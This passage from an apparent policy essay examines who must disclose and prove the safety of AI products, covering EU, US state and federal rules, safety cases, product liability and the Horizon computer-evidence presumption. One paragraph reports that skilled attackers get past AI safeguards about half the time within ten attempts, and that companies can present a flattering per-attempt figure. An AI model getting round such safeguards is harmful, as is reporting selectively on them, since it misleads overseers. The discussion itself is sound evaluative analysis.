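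But the firm would not have to explain why its safety claim depends on the nurse's entry, because the instructions need not contain a safety argument. Under England's DCB0129, by contrast, the manufacturer has to send the hospital its safety case report. The firm does have to tell the hospital about accuracy and limitations that the developer may never have described to the firm. It can get that information only by running its own tests or by having its contract require the developer to supply it.

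Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the hospital must follow the instructions, monitor the assistant, and keep any automatic logs it controls for at least six months. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If the hospital has reason to think the assistant may be dangerous even when staff follow the instructions, it must stop using the assistant and inform the supplier and the authorities. After a serious incident, it must first tell the provider, which for the triage assistant is the software firm. Article 26 does not require the hospital to tell the model's developer as well. It also does not require the hospital to test the assistant on its own patients before switching it on, although the sepsis studies show how much such a test can reveal.

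The European Commission's *Article 27* also requires public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and some other deployers to assess the effects on people's fundamental rights. A public hospital would describe how it will use the assistant, which patients it could affect, how staff will oversee it, and what the hospital will do if something goes wrong. The hospital must update the assessment if it considers that any of this has changed, as it should when it introduces the night screen. It may rely on an assessment that the provider carried out for a similar case, which saves work but also allows it to adopt an assessment that describes another hospital's wards.

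The nurse's general right to training is now weaker. The original Act required companies to ensure that their staff had a sufficient understanding of AI. Since the Omnibus, companies must take measures to support that understanding, but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

### The postponement and products already on sale

Articles 13, 25, 26 and 27 do not apply yet. They were due to start applying to many high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July, postponed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include the triage of emergency patients, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices. A triage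 assistant that also counts as a medical device could fall into both groups, and its maker would need legal advice about which date applies.

If a company has lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before the deadline, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. For example, if the triage firm makes its first sale in November 2027, it could still sell that design to private hospitals in 2032 without Article 13 instructions. A competitor that launched the same product in January 2028 would have to provide them from the first day. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design does not change.

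The exemption therefore depends on what counts as a significant change. The Parliament and Council do not settle whether replacing the underlying model counts. The measurements of changed systems suggest that it should, since a new model can invalidate every earlier safety result. But a supplier that wants to keep its exemption has a reason to call the new version a routine update, or to put off improving the product.

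The Omnibus also moves machinery out of the main high-risk rules. The Commission has to write similar requirements into the separate law on machinery, to apply by August 2028. These requirements must reflect the AI Act's section on instructions for deployers, but the Commission does not have to copy Article 25. A robot maker like RobotCorp might therefore never gain that article's right to be told about known failure modes.

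### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to developers of the most advanced models. According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), the state lets these companies design their own risk management but requires them to disclose their practices and the evidence behind them. Government bodies have powers to check the companies' claims. New York has adopted a similar framework in its RAISE Act.

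These disclosures are for the public and the state. A hospital can read them, but neither law gives it a right to conditions of use or to test results for its own configuration. The disclosures also concern much larger harms than those a hospital usually worries about. If an assistant left a few seriously ill people in the waiting room, the harm would be far below the threshold that DeepMind's outside reviewers took partly from RAISE.

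The laws could still help a deployer indirectly. When a developer has to publish its methods, outside experts can examine them and may find faults that a hospital would miss. How well this works will depend on details that Singer and colleagues consider unsettled, such as how specific the published frameworks must be. They also think California needs more capacity to evaluate models.

### Colorado's smaller replacement

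Colorado has twice passed a law with duties that developers owe directly to deployers, but none of those duties has taken effect. Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026) reports that the first law, from May 2024, was due to start in February 2026 before the state delayed it. The governor signed its replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) gives the new start date as 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it. The new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about people, such as college admissions.

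The first law would have required developers to describe foreseeable and harmful uses, training data, limitations and known discrimination risks. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* adds that they would have had 90 days to report any newly discovered discrimination risk to deployers and the attorney general. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) notes that the new law also drops the requirement for impact assessments.

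According to Bright Defense's *Colorado Rewrites Major AI Law Ahead of January 2027 Rollout*, developers must still document intended uses, known harmful uses, categories of training data, known limitations and risks, and instructions for monitoring and human oversight. They must also notify deployers of material updates. If the college's software supplier moved to a new model that scored applicants differently, it would probably have to tell the college.

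After an unfavourable decision, the deployer has 30 days to explain the tool's role to the person affected and tell them how to request more information, including the system's version number, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. To answer such a request, the deployer has to know which version it was using, and the hospital in the triage example might not.

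### The federal label for predictive health software

American hospitals have had a similar right to information about some predictive tools since January 2025. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) describes the 31 "source attributes" that suppliers of certified patient-record software had to show users. These covered who built and paid for the tool, its intended patients, its known risks, the data behind it, how the developer had validated it, how well it performed, and plans for maintaining and monitoring it. Suppliers also had to apply risk management to these tools.

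The rule covered certified software, which supported care at more than 96% of hospitals, according to Health IT Answers' *HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm Transparency*. But it covered a tool only if the developer supplied it as part of that software, as Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains. Epic would have to provide the attributes for its sepsis model, but the triage firm probably would not if it sold its assistant separately.

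In December 2025 the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) proposed to "fully remove" these requirements in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. According to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*, ONC did so because it saw no demonstrated clinical benefit and because removal matched the White House's policy of deregulating AI.

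Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, describes the office's final rule, from October 2026, as significantly scaled back. It removes 14 of the 60 certification criteria, compared with 34 in the proposal, but it still removes the AI requirements. The rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), takes effect on 27 December, 60 days after its publication on 28 October, apart from some provisions that start on 1 January 2027.

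### The duties compared

The EU dates below apply to uses listed in Annex III. Regulated products such as medical devices have a later date, August 2028.

| Law | Who gives what to whom | Who checks | Must updates be passed on? | Must unresolved doubts be disclosed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Article 53, in force | Developer gives integrators a description of the model and its data | AI Office | Yes, the developer must keep the file current | Only so far as they count as "limitations" |
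| EU Article 25, from December 2027 | Original supplier gives a new provider documents and access for testing | Usually national authorities | No specific rule | Known failure modes, unless the supplier has ruled out high-risk use |
| EU Article 13, from December 2027 | Provider gives deployers instructions | Usually national authorities | Instructions must cover planned changes and software updates | Known or foreseeable risks |
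| EU Articles 26 and 27, from December 2027 | Deployer reports dangers to the provider and authorities, and sends its rights assessment to the authorities | Usually national authorities | Yes, some deployers must update their assessment | Yes, if the deployer has reason to suspect a risk |
| SB 53 and RAISE | Developer discloses its risk management and evidence | State bodies | No direct duty to deployers | No direct duty to deployers |
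| Colorado SB 26-189, from January 2027 | Developer gives deployers uses, limitations and oversight instructions | Attorney general | Yes, if material | Known limitations and risks |
| US source attributes, until the end of 2026 | Supplier of certified software gives users 31 facts about a predictive tool | Federal certification programme | Attributes include maintenance plans | Known risks and limits |

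The AI Office replaces the national authorities when the same company or group made both the model and the system built on it (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). One authority can then see the evidence about both. When a separate company builds the system, as in the triage example, the AI Office and the national authorities share responsibility for checking the evidence.

None of these laws mentions unresolved doubts, and "known limitation" is a narrower term. The triage firm could argue that its log entry about frequent visitors recorded an odd pattern, not a limitation. If regulators accepted that argument, a company could avoid disclosing a problem by not investigating it. Article 13 leaves less room for that argument because it also covers foreseeable circumstances.

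### Trade secrets

Under Article 53 of the Act, a developer can withhold trade secrets from an integrator. The code also allows this when an integrator asks for more information, so the developer could decline the triage firm's request on that ground within the 14 days it has to respond. The developer cannot withhold trade secrets from the file for the authorities, but officials who receive it must keep it confidential.

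The duty to help a new provider under Article 25 also has an exception for trade secrets. That exception does not mention the written agreement between a model supplier and the maker of a high-risk system, though a supplier can try to negotiate the same protection. Article 13 has no trade-secret exception. The triage firm could keep its instructions to the model secret, but it could not cite secrecy to justify leaving a known danger out of the hospital's manual.

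Some protection is reasonable, because a developer that had to give every customer its training methods would soon reveal them to competitors. But an integrator cannot judge a refusal without seeing what the developer withheld. It could be a valuable secret, such as a test set, or a result that would mostly embarrass the developer, such as the model's failure on frequent visitors. Under the Act, the authorities could be the trusted outsiders that DeepMind's reviewers proposed, but they would be checking whether the supplier complied with the law, which may not answer the integrator's question.

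### Arguments about lighter duties

The Parliament and Council delayed the high-risk rules mainly because the technical standards were late and many national authorities were not ready. Companies would have had to prove compliance without an agreed method, at a higher cost than lawmakers had expected. This is a good reason to postpone duties that depend on a standard, such as one for measuring accuracy, but a weaker reason to postpone simple statements of fact. A supplier does not need a European standard to tell a hospital which version it tested or which failures it has already seen.

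In Colorado, critics considered the original duties unworkable. Nixon Peabody's *Colorado legislature passes bill to repeal and replace the Colorado AI Act* (2026) reports that a policy group agreed unanimously on the replacement, which passed 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House. This broad support suggests that the objections came from both parties. But the old law never took effect, so nobody knows what it would have cost or prevented. EPIC, a privacy group, objects in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that many of the industries likely to use these tools are exempt and that people cannot sue companies that violate their rights. The attorney general can seek up to $20,000 per violation but must first detect it.

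The federal health office made a more direct argument, that nobody had shown its label to be clinically useful. This is consistent with the research on model cards, which has not tested whether they lead to safer decisions. But the office proposed removing the label less than a year after the requirement began, leaving little time to measure any benefit. It could instead have compared hospitals that used the label with those that did not. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports savings of $1.55 billion, but that figure covers the whole rule, so we cannot tell from it how much the AI label cost.

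The Michigan sepsis study shows both the value and the limits of a label. Hospitals might have learned from a label that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, a clue that its accuracy figures could be too high. But the label would still have carried those figures, and only a local test could show how many cases the model missed. A hospital without a label can run the same test but will have less idea what to look for.

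Without a legal duty to disclose, each buyer has to ask the supplier for evidence itself. Suppose 300 hospitals each spend ten hours getting a supplier to explain how it validated a tool. That takes 3,000 hours in total, while the supplier could write one good explanation for all of them in 100 hours. Large hospitals may also get better answers than small ones because the supplier wants their business. But if only five hospitals would ever read the explanation, asking individually would take them 50 hours in total, half the time the supplier would need to write it.

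A legal duty to hand over information does not guarantee that it arrives, as the missing NHS safety reports show. The hospital could get more from a short list of facts that an inspector asks to see than from a long list that nobody checks. The list could reasonably start with the tested version, the conditions of use and the known or suspected failures, since a supplier that has tested its product properly should already have all three.

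## Who must prove safety, and what happens when the evidence is missing

The burden of proof, rather than a duty to hand over evidence, determines what happens when the evidence is missing or inconclusive. The party with the burden loses. A company that has it before a sale cannot sell its product, and an injured person who has it after an accident goes without compensation.

Suppose a regulator cannot reach a conclusion about 30 products, of which 24 are safe and 6 are dangerous. If companies have to prove safety, all 30 stay off the market, and the public loses 24 safe products to avoid 6 dangerous ones. If the regulator has to prove danger, all 30 go on sale. The first rule is better if a dangerous product does more than four times as much harm as a safe one does good. A nuclear reactor easily meets that condition, and a spelling checker does not. Nobody has measured the harm or the benefit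 of a triage assistant well.

### Permission, self-declaration and voluntary promises

In Britain, a company that wants to run a nuclear site or an offshore oil platform must first persuade a regulator that it can do so safely. The offshore rule followed the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha platform, which killed 167 people. Sujan and colleagues (2016) describe the safety case as the accepted way for a company in these industries to show that it is disciplined in managing risk. If the company leaves out an important analysis, the regulator can refuse permission without having to show that the plant is dangerous.

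Many other products go on sale after the company declares that they meet the rules. Under the EU AI Act, the makers of most systems listed in Annex III will assess their own compliance without an outside body. An authority can investigate later, but by then people are using the product and the authority has to find the fault. England's DCB0129 also relies on manufacturers to assess their own products. The FAA's arrangement with Boeing was a mixture, since the aeroplane needed approval but Boeing's employees did much of the checking.

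Developers of the most advanced AI models have mostly made voluntary promises about safety. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*, counted at least 12 companies with a published safety framework, more than twice as many as a year earlier. A framework describes the tests and precautions a company intends to use as its models become more capable. The company chooses the tests, decides what counts as passing and can rewrite the document.

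These promises can still change what a company does. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each added stronger safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models could help someone make a biological weapon. The companies had no proof of danger but treated the missing evidence as a reason for caution, much as a nuclear regulator would. However, no outsider could have made them do this under a voluntary framework.

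A company that judges its own safeguards can also choose a flattering measure. Bengio and colleagues report that skilled attackers get past safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, each would succeed about 7% of the time (1 − 0.5^0.1 ≈ 0.067). The company could then truthfully report that its safeguards stop about 93% of attempts, and leave out the 50% success rate over ten attempts.

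California's SB 53 makes some of this disclosure compulsory, and Singer and colleagues note that Illinois has adopted a similar framework. They defend the approach as a way to give governments evidence for later rules, since acting too early may fix bad rules in place and waiting may leave people exposed to serious risks. In the meantime, a developer can usually release a model without first persuading anyone outside the company that it is safe.

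### The Nimrod Review and "paper safety"

Requiring a company to prove safety does not guarantee that it will look hard for danger. On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The Ministry of Defence had a safety case for the aircraft. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave examined how the accident happened in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

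The Nimrod's safety case took nearly four years to produce and cost more than £400,000, according to passages quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Haddon-Cave found it "riddled with errors" and concluded that it had missed the key dangers. Most of the people involved had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they were collecting support for a conclusion they had already reached.

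Haddon-Cave found similar faults in a significant proportion of the ministry's other safety cases. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* lists some of them, including excessive length, obscure language and a failure to focus on the major hazards. The ministry also routinely gave the work to consultants, some of whom might never have seen the type of aircraft they were writing about.

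Critics of safety cases often cite the Nimrod. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* uses it to illustrate a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe and spend little time making it safe. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, is one of the best-known critics. In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, Wilkinson objected that her paper on safety cases gave much more space to the Nimrod than to researchers who had found benefits. Wilkinson thought the paper contained useful reminders of the limits of safety cases but did not show that they fail in general.

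Wilkinson also conceded that there is little rigorous evidence that safety cases work, because it is hard to prove that a document prevented an accident. If an industry averages one major accident every 20 years and safety cases would halve that rate, the chance of 20 years without an accident is about 37% without safety cases and 61% with them. Two decades without a major accident would therefore be only weak evidence that safety cases had helped. *Safety Cases* (Habli, 2020), a paper by researchers who work on the method, asks how anyone could appraise the evidence for it.

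The Nimrod case supports having an independent judge more than it supports abolishing safety cases. The Ministry of Defence owned the aircraft, flew it and decided whether it was safe enough to fly, so the Ministry did not have to convince a sceptical outsider with its safety case. Haddon-Cave recalls in *"Piper 25" Oil & Gas UK Conference* (Judiciary of England and Wales) that he made 84 recommendations, many of them about clarifying who was responsible for what. The government accepted almost all of them and set up a separate authority to regulate military aviation.

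Haddon-Cave still saw value in safety cases. In a lecture to the nuclear industry, he compared building one to maintaining a motorcycle, which can be tedious or rewarding depending on one's attitude (Haddon-Cave, 2017). A regulator cannot easily inspect a company's attitude, but it can ask the company for the strongest reasons to think its product is dangerous, as the reviewers of DeepMind's safety case asked themselves. If a triage firm gave none, that would suggest it had not looked hard for them.

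### Compensation under the new EU rules

An injured person usually has to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. This is hard when the company has all the evidence. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, makes proof easier for products that go on the market from 9 December 2026. It applies to software, but not to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a business.

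Suppose a frequent visitor to an emergency department becomes seriously ill after the assistant suggests too low a level. If the patient presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court must order the software firm to disclose relevant evidence it has, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. The firm cannot refuse just because the material is a trade secret, though the court can keep it confidential. The court can also require the firm to present the evidence in a form that people can easily understand, so handing over 10,000 pages of raw logs might not be enough.

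In some situations, the court must presume part of what the patient would otherwise have to prove. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

| Situation | The court presumes | Triage example |
|---|---|---|
| The company fails to disclose relevant evidence | A defect | The firm withholds its log of low suggestions for frequent visitors |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | A defect | The firm left a known danger out of instructions the law required |
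| An obvious malfunction in normal use caused the damage | A defect | The assistant gave every patient that night the same level |
| The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | A causal link | The patient got worse while waiting too long |
| Proof is excessively difficult, for example because of technical complexity, but the patient shows that a defect or causal link is likely | A defect, a causal link or both | Nobody can explain why the model gave a low level |

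The first presumption makes it risky to hide a log, but a firm that avoided investigating frequent visitors would have less to hand over than one that found a problem. The last presumption reduces this advantage because the patient does not need to find the exact fault. The patient still has to show that a fault is likely. This may require paying an expert to test the assistant, and the developer may have retired the version the hospital used.

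Under the directive, the firm also owes the patient full compensation for a defective product even if the nurse made a mistake in accepting the low suggestion. The firm cannot escape that liability through a contract, but the patient's own fault can reduce the amount.

### When an integrator or a hospital changes the product

The triage firm is responsible for the whole assistant, including any defect in the model it built in. The model's developer can also be liable if a defect in the model made the assistant defective. The patient can then claim the full amount from either company, and the one that pays can try to recover a share from the other. The firm may have given up that right by contract if the developer is a small company.

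The developer has a defence if it can prove that the defect came from the assistant's design or from the firm's instructions. A clear record of the tested configuration and the conditions of use would help it prove this. For example, the developer could show that it had advised against medical use without human review and that the firm designed a screen that made such review unlikely. The defence gives developers a financial reason to write precise conditions, but it might also tempt them to write so many that no customer could meet them all.

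Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then puts it on the market or into service, takes on the manufacturer's liability. Unless other safety rules set their own test, a change is substantial if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way not foreseen in the original risk assessment, and creates or increases a danger. A company that fine-tuned the assistant for children and resold it could easily meet this definition. It would escape liability if it proved that the defect lay in a part it had not affected. That could be very hard to prove, because fine-tuning a model on harmless examples can weaken unrelated safeguards.

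The night screen is a harder case. If the software firm supplied it at the hospital's request, the firm made the change and remains responsible. If the hospital's own technicians reprogrammed the display, the hospital might count as a manufacturer. But the directive defines putting a product into service as its first use in a commercial activity, and it is unclear whether that covers a public hospital changing software for its own wards.

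The definition may also give firms a reason to write less in their risk assessments. If the firm wrote down that a hospital might introduce a faster screen, it foresaw the change, so the hospital is less likely to become responsible. Writing less would still be risky, because courts also consider reasonably foreseeable use when they judge whether the original product was defective.

Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, damage to private property or loss of private data. An injured worker could sue over a robot with faulty code, but RobotCorp could not use the directive to recover a lost contract. National courts have not yet applied the new presumptions to an AI product, so nobody knows how much evidence they will require to consider a defect "likely".

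### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

English criminal courts have handled a similar gap in knowledge almost the opposite way. Sub-postmasters, who ran local post offices, had to use an accounting system called Horizon. When Horizon showed a shortfall in a branch's accounts, the Post Office often treated it as real and prosecuted the sub-postmaster. Courts wrongly convicted hundreds of people on false evidence caused by software faults.

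The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains how the rules on proving a computer's reliability changed in England and Wales. Until 2000, anyone who relied on a computer's records in court had to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the records. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended dropping this requirement, and since 2000 courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly. If a defendant can show that it may not have been, the side relying on the evidence must prove that it was.

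A sub-postmaster who wanted to show that Horizon was unreliable needed information about its faults, which the Post Office and its supplier held. In February 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti told the House of Lords that prosecutors should have to give a reasonable demonstration that their software is reliable, so that the defence could examine and challenge it (Hansard's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). Criminal defendants are presumed innocent until proven guilty, and presuming that the prosecution's main evidence is reliable weakens that protection.

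The presumption is also flawed because a system's general reliability doesn't show that its result in a particular case is correct. Suppose 10,000 branches each produce 12 monthly accounts a year, and the software creates a false shortfall in 1 account in 10,000. That makes 12 false shortfalls a year. If dishonest staff cause another 12, half of the shortfalls are false even though the software gets 99.99% of accounts right. A court told only the 99.99% figure would greatly overestimate the chance that a defendant was guilty.

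### What came of the 2025 review

The government asked for views on the presumption between January and April 2025. It was considering changing the rule for software-generated evidence, such as Horizon's accounts, but not for photographs, text messages or breathalyser readings. Its examples of software that a new rule might cover included automated reporting from handheld devices used in hospitals. It promised a summary of the responses "in due course" but does not appear to have published one.

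*PROBabLE Futures Submission in response to Call for Evidence* (Lawal, Paul and colleagues, 2025) would put the burden for software and AI evidence on the prosecution and its expert witnesses. The Law Society, which represents solicitors, told the government not to assume computers are flawless. It asked for disclosure of a system's technical standards and performance, and for similar protection in civil cases, Computer Weekly reported.

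*Establishing innocence when computer data indicates guilt* (2024) places more weight on disclosure than on the presumption. This is a serious objection to relying on a new presumption alone. If the Post Office had told defendants what it knew about Horizon's faults, they could have challenged the evidence under the existing rule. But a defendant has to know enough to ask for the right records. In Westminster Brief's transcript of the March 2026 Lords debate, Baroness Kidron asks how somebody harmed by a software error could argue their case without access to the system.

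In that debate, Chakrabarti proposed an amendment to abolish the presumption, then withdrew it. The amendment would still have let courts accept computer evidence that nobody challenged or could reasonably challenge. Lord Arbuthnot, who had met the minister, understood that she preferred to change the rules of court procedure. He complained that this would leave the "absurdity" of the presumption in place, and pointed out that France, Germany and India are stricter about computer evidence and "their criminal processes have not ground to a halt" (Hansard).

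The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) give the opposing argument. The committee, which includes judges, lawyers and the Director of Public Prosecutions, discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of having to establish in every case that a computer worked correctly. Thousands of routine driving cases depend on computer records, so requiring an expert for each one could overwhelm the courts. Chakrabarti's version avoids most of this problem because it concentrates on evidence that someone has a reasonable basis to challenge.

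The committee approved draft rules on second-hand evidence from computers and sent them for discussion with the peers who took part in the debate. *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, most of which came into force on 5 October, do not change the part on such evidence. Almost two years after the review began, English courts still presume that computers work.

A proposed US federal Rule 707 would apply the reliability test for expert witnesses to some computer-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2026) recommended no action on the rule for now and reported plans for further study.

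### The case for placing the burden on each party

Developers know most about the model because they have the training data, the engineers and the retired versions. One good test by a developer can also serve every customer, so it seems reasonable to make developers prove what the model can do and disclose how it fails. But a developer cannot prove that nurses on a particular ward enter a level before they see the model's suggestion. If it had to prove safety in every possible setting, it would either refuse to sell to hospitals or make up a confident claim about wards it had never seen.

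As the deployer, the hospital chooses the screen, the staffing and the patients on those wards, and it can stop using the assistant tomorrow. It is therefore best placed to show that the conditions of use are met, provided somebody has told it what they are. Without that information, a duty to prove safety mostly produces paperwork, because NHS safety officers with less than three days a year for each system cannot reconstruct a developer's testing.

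There is the least reason to make operators prove safety, yet they often have to explain the failure, as the sub-postmasters who operated Horizon did. In Tempe, prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable and charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She had been inattentive, but she had no control over the disabled emergency braking or the one-person crews. An operator should answer for failing to do a task that a person can realistically do, but the company that relies on the task should have to prove that it is realistic.

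The engineers' contract divides the work between developer and deployer in much this way, but it does not cover risks that neither party listed. Someone has to take responsibility for the combined product, and the best candidate is the company that puts it on the market, since that company chose the parts and profits from selling them together. The Product Liability Directive reaches much the same result. But a small integrator may depend on a developer many times its size, so if it bears the liability, it also needs a right to the developer's evidence.

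### Amodei's proposal and the charge of regulatory capture

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation for the companies that build the most advanced models (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies and give the government power to block risky training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, though Amodei opposes a general pause.

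This would replace some voluntary promises with duties, but the effect of the power to block training would depend on who has to prove what. If officials have to show that a training run is dangerous, they need evidence that is mostly held by the company. If the company has to show that the run is safe enough, the run is blocked when evidence is missing, as work would be at a nuclear site. Evaluators inside the company would help in either case, because they could see results before anyone chose which ones to publish.

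Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". The term means that companies bend regulation to their own advantage, often at the expense of smaller rivals. The worry has some basis, because an assessment that cost $5 million would take 0.05% of the annual revenue of a company earning $10 billion, but half that of a company earning $10 million. Anthropic would also strongly influence how the tests worked, because it already runs many of its own.

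A rule that applied only to the most expensive training runs would exempt most small companies, so the objection is strongest against badly chosen thresholds and tests that only one company's methods can pass. Amodei has a stake in the outcome, which is a good reason for someone else to write the details. But his stake doesn't justify letting developers keep judging their own evidence, an arrangement that also suits large companies.

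### A customer that refused the conditions

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began when the company asked for assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and a federal appeals court upheld the designation 2–1 in September 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

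A ban on autonomous weapons can be a condition of use in the engineering sense, if the developer's evidence covers only systems in which a person makes the final decision. A customer can address that restriction by producing its own safety evidence for the new use. A ban on mass surveillance is mainly an ethical limit, and more testing would not resolve it, since a surveillance system could work exactly as its developer claimed and still violate people's rights.

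The court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. The hospital in the triage example shares part of that concern, because it depends on a developer that can retire the version the hospital tested. A military customer has even stronger reasons to want a model that nobody can change without its agreement. But a contract could fix the model's version while keeping the limits on its use.

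In August, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, after Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider it. If the ruling survives, other suppliers may hesitate to state limits that a powerful customer dislikes. A customer that rejects a supplier's conditions could reasonably take on the burden of showing that its own use is safe, but nothing in the dispute so far has required the Pentagon to do so.

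### Who bears the burden at each stage

| Stage | In law | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| Opening a nuclear site or offshore platform in Britain | The operating company must persuade a regulator | The company, though a poor safety case can assume its conclusion |
| Releasing an advanced AI model | The developer has duties to document or disclose in the EU and some US states, but usually needs no approval | The developer sets its own tests, and outsiders have to find what it missed |
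| Selling a high-risk AI product in the EU | The provider must show compliance from December 2027 or August 2028, often by assessing itself | Until then, the customer has to ask for evidence |
| Introducing software in an NHS hospital | The manufacturer and the hospital must each write a safety case report | Often nobody, since about 70% of deployments in the 2025 survey had neither report |
| Changing a product in the EU | Whoever substantially modifies and supplies it can take on the manufacturer's liability | The customer often has to notice the change and test again |
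| Working with the system | The operator does not have to prove that the system is safe | The operator may have to explain a failure without seeing the evidence |
| Claiming compensation in the EU for a product sold from 9 December 2026 | The injured person, until a presumption moves the burden to the company | Unknown, because courts have not yet decided any cases |
| Facing computer evidence in an English criminal trial | The prosecution must prove guilt, but the court presumes that the computer worked | The defendant has to find signs of a fault in a system that someone else controls |
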